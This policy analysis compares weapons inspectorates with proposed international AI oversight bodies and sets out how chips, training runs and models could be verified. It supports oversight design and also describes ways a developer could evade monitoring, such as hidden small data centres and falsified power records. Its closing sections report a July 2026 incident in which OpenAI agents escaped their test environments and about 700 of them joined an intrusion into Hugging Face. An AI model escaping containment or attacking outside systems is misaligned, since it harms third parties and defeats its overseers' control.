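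UNMOVIC still relied on governments for information. American and French planes flew over Iraq for it, and intelligence services suggested sites to inspect. The CIA later acknowledged that it had not told the inspectors about 21 of the 105 sites it considered most worth visiting. Blix said after the war that inspectors had found something of interest at only about three of the suggested sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

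An inspectorate with its own staff can accept borrowed intelligence fairly safely if it can check it on site, as the IAEA did in 1991 and UNMOVIC did in 2003. The greater danger is what the governments that supply it leave out, because inspectors cannot check information they never receive.

### The test-ban sensors

An inspectorate can avoid some of this dependence by running its own sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which now work. Seismometers record shaking in the ground, underwater microphones and pressure sensors pick up sound waves, and air samplers catch radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organisation in Vienna analyses the stations' data and shares them with all member states, so a small country can examine much the same evidence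 as the United States.

The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. It needed no declaration or permission from North Korea, because the shaking from an explosion crosses borders. Few other weapons activities give off such a strong signal. Growing bacteria in a laboratory, for example, causes no shaking that could be detected from another country.

Host countries own the stations in the organisation's network and usually operate them, though the treaty puts the stations under the organisation's authority and it pays for most of them. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending data shortly after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Russia later restored the connections. A host can hide local evidence by cutting off its own stations, but it cannot switch off those in other countries, so it would have more trouble hiding a large explosion.

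The organisation also leaves each member government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. It reports the event's location, its size and the kind of signals it produced. Inspectors could visit the site to settle the question, but only after the treaty enters into force. Nine of the states whose ratification it needs, including China, Russia and the United States, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

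### The size and cost of two inspectorates

The IAEA's nuclear safeguards and the OPCW's chemical inspections are the two largest permanent systems in which an international body sends its own inspectors to check on weapons. The IAEA figures come from its summary of 2023 and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The figures for the OPCW's budget and planned inspections come from a decision by its member states (OPCW, 2025).

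| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 848 in the safeguards department | Roughly 500 in the whole organisation |
| Inspectors | About 275 | The decision asks for an "adequate number" |
| Inspections and other visits a year | 3,136 | 210 at industrial sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027 |
| Days in the field a year | 14,302 | About 1,000 (estimate) |
| Verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million, plus €40.2 million not yet funded | €33.2 million |
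| Total regular budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |

The estimate of OPCW field days covers only industrial sites. It assumes that each inspection takes three people, and that four in five inspections last one day and the rest last four. Each year the OPCW inspects only a small share of the several thousand chemical plants open to it, and relies on the others not knowing when they will be inspected. India's statement to the other member states, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), gives 241 inspections a year as the normal number before the pandemic.

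The IAEA says it has "over 275" inspectors. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the number at about 800, which probably includes everyone in the safeguards department. The difference matters when planning a new inspectorate, because the department has about two other employees for each inspector, including analysts, technicians and people who maintain equipment. UNMOVIC's team in Iraq had a similar ratio, with about 160 other staff for 100 inspectors.

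An IAEA inspector spends about 52 days a year in the field. A visit takes four to five days of inspectors' time, for example two people for two days. In 2023 the IAEA's safeguards department had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. That comes to about €13,300 for each day in the field, or €61,000 for each visit, including the cost of laboratories, cameras and analysts.

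The IAEA's workload is growing faster than its inspectors' time in the field. An older IAEA leaflet lists 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards and 13,612 days in the field. By 2023 the material had grown by 11% and the field days by 5%. Cameras and remote monitoring can make up some of the difference, but they need funding. For 2026 the member states refused the IAEA a 3.8% increase to cover inflation. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA explains that its regular budget covers inspections, while improvements to its tools increasingly depend on voluntary funding and help from member states.

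Even the regular budget is not secure, and governments that cannot give inspectors orders can still leave them without money to travel by not paying on time. According to the EU, IAEA members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions when the 2025 accounts closed, nearly a third of that year's total. The United States and China together provide 45% of the budget, and the Korea Times reports that both have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without large payments soon. At the OPCW, 32 states were behind with their payments in late 2025.

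## The proposed international AI bodies and what each would be given

No international body yet inspects AI developers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. By December 2026, governments had set up a scientific panel, a regular conference and a China-led cooperation organisation, and several dozen leaders had signed statements asking for more. Researchers have proposed bodies with much greater powers, but they often don't say who would do the work or what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

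### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent governments. They write a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can add shorter briefs. The Assembly wanted the reports to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, and it excluded military AI.

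In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update. But its members have no right to enter a company, question its staff or test an unreleased model. They can study such an incident only after the company or an outside investigator publishes an account of it.

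The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference open to every UN member. It first met in July 2026, and allAfrica (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. This helps coordination, because a few rich countries had dominated earlier meetings. The Dialogue's chairs summarise what governments tell them, and no government has to act on the summary. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Dialogue.

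### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text of a statement that Norway and Finland published on 21 September 2026. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

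Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the first version, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries met online in October and left it to experts to discuss possible international mechanisms. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that there were 32 countries by late November.

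The third request is the closest thing to an official design for an international AI body, but it is only half a sentence long. "Enable verification" could mean employing inspectors or publishing a manual for national ones. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold seems like a job for a small secretariat, but someone must first establish that the model has crossed it. If the developer does the measuring, the institution would depend on reports from the party it was supposed to monitor, much as the Security Council did in 1950. The leaders did not mention staff, money or any consequence for a developer that failed to report.

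In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of current AI methods, also asked for an international oversight body. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report, they were more specific about what it should watch. They wanted developers to isolate models from outside networks during tests, independent observers to oversee the tests, and a register of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection, even though the Commission's president had signed the Call.

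### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives their full statement. Unlike the Call for Control, it was signed by companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The developers promised to disclose what their models can do and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of room to decide that an evaluation is not appropriate. Governments and companies agreed to work on common evaluation methods, publish findings that are not sensitive, and report serious incidents faster. National authorities would oversee compliance. The signatories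 agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help, and they created no international body.

The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies. At Bridgetown two weeks later, Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but that the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration sets no shared risk limit that a company could be shown to have broken.

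Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country's market. Governments could enforce this condition because developers want to reach customers in their countries, but the signatories did not include it in the declaration.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as saying the framework should be "backed by independent and credible oversight". He wanted it to cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and help for countries that cannot do this work alone.

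Gill explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres did not say who would carry out the independent oversight. If national regulators do it, the framework would coordinate them, but an international body would need access to the developers, which the framework could provide only through a treaty or some other binding agreement.

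The immediate problem for most of the countries at Bridgetown was a shortage of people who could assess an AI system or respond to an attack. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a government buying AI services should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. This would protect a small country from some harm without an international inspectorate, but the government would still have to judge when to cut the model off.

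Guterres has also proposed a fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in poorer countries, with an initial target of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm promises of money in the hosts' closing statement and no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for the framework.

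### What the United States and China want

The United States has opposed giving the UN authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Since the United States objected to a panel that summarises published research, it is unlikely to accept UN inspectors soon.

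The administration prefers commitments from US companies. On 3 December officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed a voluntary pledge in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House, says the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would therefore choose and pay their own auditors.

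China publicly supports international AI governance and has created an organisation for it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the total later reached 38 and that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. The main functions listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which requires inspecting Chinese developers.

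At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, and connects this with American limits on chip exports. China might see an international body as a way to loosen those limits, while many American officials would want one to enforce them.

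WAICO members can also join the other initiatives. Kazakhstan signed both WAICO's founding agreement and the Call for Control. The United States and China have set up an AI hotline, so each seems more willing to talk to the other directly than to submit to a third party.

American developers have suggested arrangements that might suit Washington better. OpenAI suggested an international body in May 2026, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States. US leadership would give it better access to the leading developers and a government able to compel them. But other members would depend on the United States to supervise its own companies. That might still be better than nothing, especially if other countries could send their own evaluators.

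Europeans have kept pressing for something broader. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The most common suggestion for a stronger body is a nuclear-style agency. The Elders, a group of senior former leaders, want new institutions that draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post of May 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers could release a model.

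These powers go beyond the IAEA's, because IAEA inspectors can report a plant but cannot close it. An authority that limits the release of a model would need a way to enforce its decisions, and the founders did not describe one. They also did not say who would employ the inspectors, though they thought tracking compute and energy use would help find the projects.

One of critics' objections to the nuclear comparison is that the IAEA counts a material that is hard to make and easy to recognise, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on suitable computers. Supporters answer that frontier training still depends on scarce chips. This reply works better for training than for use, and it weakens as methods improve. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to a fixed amount of compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a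 developer could reach the forbidden level of ability with an eighth of the permitted compute. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more companies under its supervision. The IAEA has never had to revise its figure for the plutonium needed to make a bomb nearly as quickly.

The IAEA also inspects only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers. Two of those powers, the United States and China, have most of the frontier AI developers, so an AI agency with the same exemptions would have limited access to the countries where inspection matters most.

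Supporters can point to the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites for 13 years. Both governments accepted the inspections because each gained the same rights over the other. The treaty shows that powerful rivals can agree to intrusive inspections, but it worked without an international agency, so it supports a bilateral arrangement at least as well as a global one.

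Another difference is what members get in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency could offer computing power and training. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Such help would probably attract poorer countries, but it would mostly win over governments with little frontier AI to inspect, because the United States and China do not need it.

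The time needed to set up an international body and strengthen its powers may be the most practical difficulty. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the stronger inspection rules date from 1997. AI developers produce a new generation of models in months. Governments can move much faster after a shock, as they did with UNSCOM, but that case was unusual because Iraq had just lost a war.

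On balance, the comparison is useful for deciding how inspectors should work but much less useful for predicting whether the leading AI powers would let them in.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would examine whether each country regulates its own AI developers to an agreed standard, and certify the countries that do. It would not inspect developers itself. Certified countries could ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so that a country that ignored the trade rules would lose its own certificate.

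The idea comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies assess governments and governments supervise companies. Under this arrangement, the body needs fewer people, and its staff do not have to see a company's most valuable secrets. It also needs no enforcement power of its own, because members carry out enforcement at their borders.

The weakness is that members must be willing to punish a large economy. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that combats money laundering, shows how hard this is. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, and its blacklist has mainly contained smaller or already isolated countries such as North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Refusing to certify the United States or China would be harder still. If software companies everywhere use AI, a ban on goods whose supply chains involve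 American AI could cover a large share of world trade, and few governments would impose it.

The assessors would also rely heavily on national regulators for information. If a regulator had missed a dangerous project, or had been told to ignore it, its paperwork would still look good. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project into its military. For countries with a few developers and an honest regulator, though, certification seems the most workable of the detailed designs.

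### A joint laboratory

Some researchers would rather have governments build advanced AI together, as European countries built the physics laboratory CERN. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes the most extreme version, in which a single international consortium would develop advanced AI and its members would ban everyone else from doing so.

This is the only design in which an international body would direct AI development. Its managers could tell their own employees to stop a training run, and would not need to rely on a company's account of the results. The laboratory is also meant to be highly secure, which would be difficult with staff from rival countries. An engineer on loan from a government might copy the model weights for that government, and UNSCOM's experience suggests that the managers might not find out.

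The consortium would also need an inspectorate, because it could not find out whether anyone else was breaking the ban just by directing one laboratory. The inspectorate would need much the same access to data centres as a nuclear-style agency. The paper explicitly leaves out the rules for enforcing the ban and whether governments would agree to it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a milder version, a joint project that would study safety and leave companies free to build models. It would not need a ban, but its researchers would need access to the companies' best models, which the companies might refuse for security reasons. It could also draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they might do more good. The project would be a good source of independent expertise, but it would not supervise anyone.

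### A treaty against the largest training runs

The most detailed design is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual outside estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under monitoring. Owners of more than a handful of the most advanced chips would have to keep them in declared facilities.

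The coalition would have a technical body to track chips, check how owners use them and inspect suspicious sites. It could also receive intelligence from member governments. This mix of inspections and intelligence resembles the combination that worked best in Iraq. The treaty would also ban some kinds of research. That ban would be much harder to verify, because a few people with modest computers can do research without leaving the traces a large data centre does.

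Members would act against violators themselves, rather than leaving it to the technical body, and could go as far as using force. This might work against a small country. If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would have to confront it, and the inspectors would mainly help by showing the rest of the world who was at fault.

The authors acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new training methods could make it less effective. They also start from the belief that the danger is extreme, which many governments do not share. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller might accept their system for tracking chips but choose a much higher limit.

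### Comparing the mandates with the means

In the table, "blank" means that the proposal leaves the matter open.

| Body or proposal | Task | Own staff | Source of information | Means of compulsion | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Advise | 40 experts, with UN support | Existing research | None | UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Global Dialogue | Coordinate | UN support only | Governments and other participants | None | UN resources and voluntary contributions |
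| Call for Control | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Paris Call | Coordinate testing and incident reports | No new body | Companies and outside evaluators | Left to national authorities | Blank |
| Bridgetown framework | Coordinate national safety measures | Blank | Tests and incident reports | Blank | Blank; a separate fund seeks $3 billion |
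| Nuclear-style agency, as OpenAI's founders described it | Supervise | Blank | Inspections, audits, tracking of compute | Limits on release, enforcement blank | Blank |
| Certification of countries | Supervise national regulators | Assessors, number blank | National regulators | Members' trade bans | Blank |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Direct its own laboratory | Its own researchers | Its own work; blank for rival projects | Members' ban on rivals, enforcement blank | Member states |
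| Draft treaty against large training runs | Verify limits on training and research | A technical body with inspectors | Chip tracking, inspections, members' intelligence | Members' action, up to force | Member states |

The official proposals leave more details unspecified than the academic ones, partly because dozens of governments had to agree on every word. Leaders who disagree about inspectors can still sign a request to explore an institution. But leaving out details also makes it easy to set up a body that has an ambitious title but very little staff or capability.

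Governments could probably equip a body for the Call's last task, convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold, before they could equip one for the others. The body would need people who can run or check evaluations and a right to test models before release. It would not need power over developers, because the states at the meeting would decide what to do. Even this limited mandate depends on access to companies in the United States and China. Until at least one of those governments agrees, the body could test only models that developers volunteer and those whose weights are already public.

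## What an AI oversight body would have to see, and how it could

An oversight body has to find out that a dangerous model exists before it can convene states about it. It would need to know where the advanced chips are, what large training runs they are used for, what the finished models can do, and what has gone wrong at the developers. Some sources of this information are ready to use, but others are still mostly proposals.

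| What the body needs to know | Sources it could use soon | Sources that need development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Owners' declarations, sales records, satellite pictures, electricity data, site visits | Tracking of every new chip from the factory |
| What large runs they perform | Developers' declarations, interviews, whistleblowers | Logs kept by the chips, devices that read traffic between chips, power sensors |
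| What the models can do | Tests of released models, and of unreleased ones if the developer agrees | Tests that protect the developer's secrets and that it cannot rig |
| What has gone wrong | Reports from companies and victims, whistleblowers | Automatic monitoring that outsiders can check |

National intelligence agencies might contribute to every row.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues identify four ways to break a rule on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A developer can lie about what it ran, honestly declare a run that the rules forbid, use declared chips for a secret run, or own chips that nobody knows about. A government that wants to cheat will choose the way least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is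 about 30%.

The same paper describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These last three could start fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

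### Checking declared chips at random

Suppose a country declares a million chips, and a share f of them took part in a forbidden training run. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 1 − f chance of picking an innocent one. The chance of picking only innocent chips in n checks is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip is about:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of chips are in violation, inspectors need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 299 checks would work almost as well for ten million chips as for one million. The share in violation matters much more, and if it is 0.1%, inspectors need 2,995 checks.

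The formula assumes that the inspectors choose the chips and that checking a chip involved in a violation always exposes it. If 1% of the chips were involved and half of the checks on those chips reveal nothing, the inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of how this could work for AI. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) At random moments, each chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, along with a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. An inspector would later confirm the chip's serial number, read the fingerprints, and look for signs of tampering. The developer would then have to produce a record of the training run that led to each snapshot. Repeating parts of the run would show whether the record was genuine.

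A chip used in a forbidden run might not have saved a snapshot at the right time. If chips save one every ten days on average, about 95% would save at least one in a month, so allowing for missed snapshots adds only slightly to the number of checks. A harder problem is that several companies could each lend a few chips to the same forbidden run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from that.

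He estimated how many inspectors this would take with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the time. A training run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 1,300 of them, or 0.013% of the stock, for 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had. By the same arithmetic, enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would take about 2,300 inspectors, and a limit of 10^26 would take about 23.

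These figures need two qualifications. The method is only reliable for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because snapshots from before a run passed the limit can't prove that it did. Companies also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Until inspectors can reliably distinguish that work from AI work, Shavit thinks some chips would have to be exempt from logging.

### Chips that nobody declared

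Random checks cover only declared chips. Suppose a company declares 90,000 chips, uses them all lawfully, and hides another 10,000 in a second building. Inspectors could check all 90,000 and find no violation. The IAEA's inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem, because the declaration they checked was correct but incomplete.

Shavit therefore wanted governments to record who owns each chip from the moment it leaves the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is technically feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, so a secret factory for frontier chips is not practical at present.

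Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Using public sources, Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but found the buildings for only about 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a bigger effort would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

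Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

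How much this matters depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above fixed limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The times in the table assume the chips work at 40% of their top speed. The middle column is for a training run roughly the size of GPT-4's.

| Hidden site | Chance of discovery by satellite | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 2 × 10^25 | Time for 10^27 |
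|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Low | 29 days | 19 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Good, unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 2 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | High, though disguise is possible | 7 hours | 6 days | 9 to 10 months |

If the limit on training compute were 10^27 operations, a body could ignore small hidden sites and concentrate on very large ones. But a developer could exceed a limit of 10^24 within a month, in a building that satellites would probably overlook. The strictest limits would therefore require the best detection, and soon, because better training methods keep reducing the compute required for a given ability.

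Electricity records can narrow the search. Scher and Thiergart put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and a data centre tends to draw power steadily day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so someone would still have to visit to tell them apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty against large training runs, points out that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less secret. But a government that controls the power company can falsify its records or give a hidden site its own generator. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers would be large enough.

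### What the chips are doing

A satellite picture of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The developer can declare what they are doing, but an outsider needs a way to check.

Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed evidence. A chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a particular model. Some of the necessary features already exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones, sometimes on small budgets. A government that owns the chips can also spend as long as it likes taking them apart. Manufacturers cannot repair most hardware flaws after a chip is sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

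Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because technicians can add them to existing data centres and both sides can examine the design. One kind would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. It would also be useless if the data were encrypted and the inspectors had no key.

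Power sensors are simpler. Inspectors would use their readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then subtract the operations that the developer declared. A large difference would suggest a secret run. Trusted computers could also repeat random parts of the declared run to check whether the results matched. But an imprecise estimate could hide a secret run. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s is uncertain by 5%, the owner could secretly use 5,000 of them, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about six days.

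The UN Scientific Advisory Board is somewhat more optimistic. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the board's brief, outsiders may be able to verify the amount of compute, the location of data centres, the origin of training data and compliance with safety procedures in the near term. This seems plausible if the developer opens its records to auditors. If a government falsifies the records, the origin of training data would be much harder to check than the location of a data centre, because data leaves no comparable physical trace. The board suggests starting with compute tracking and adding hardware tools later, which fits the state of the technology.

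### What the models can do

A body could test any model on sale, but this would miss models a developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer version. And tests of a finished product reveal little about how the developer trained it.

A right to test models before release would therefore have to cover those the developer never plans to release. The body would also need good tests. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, since even a perfect set of tests is no help if the testers don't know a model exists. Existing evaluations are limited, and a model may score low only because the testers did not find the right way to bring out an ability. Verifying a score is still useful because it stops a developer from inventing one, but it does not prove that the model is safe.

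### Staff, spies and public sources

People can reveal violations that no instrument would detect. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews by international officials, as highly feasible and usable within a year. The contributor list for GPT-4 has 287 names, and the list for Google's Gemini has 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%.

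The independence is doubtful, though, because a government would choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely. It would also keep the group small, and AI systems that write code and run experiments make small teams more practical. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors would help, because a worried employee would not have to take the risk of making first contact.

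Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's permission, but an international body would depend on what they chose to share. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other. As in Iraq, their accusations would be much more useful if inspectors could check them on site.

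The IAEA's way of combining sources of information may be more useful to an AI body than any single nuclear inspection technique. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The tools supply three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news articles and tips from other governments. Analysts compare all three to find contradictions.

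Krawec thinks the IAEA's database of public information is the easiest tool to copy. Software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and subject. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. Researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. Krawec considers voluntary reports by developers moderately feasible. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre are the least feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. But these lists would probably help inspectors most, since a public database would contain little about a company that discloses nothing.

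### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was running internal tests of its models' hacking skills. The break-in is a good test of these sources because several organisations have published accounts of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in the company's research systems more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them.

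The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies told the public the next day in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026).

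A rule requiring developers to report incidents they know about would not have produced a report from OpenAI before 20 July. An international body would have heard of the attack from the victim first, without knowing whose agents were involved. Reports of earlier escapes from test environments might have given it some warning, but only if OpenAI had recognised that those escapes were important. An outside evaluator working inside the company might have recognised this.

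Most of the other sources would have missed the problem. OpenAI could have declared all its chips and training runs correctly and the attack would still have happened. Tests of released models would not have helped much either, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The models were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the monitoring it applies to its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, but it suggests that an oversight body should ask how a company monitors its internal tests as well as its public products.

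By 29 July OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done. It was also working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could not have established this without the company's internal records.

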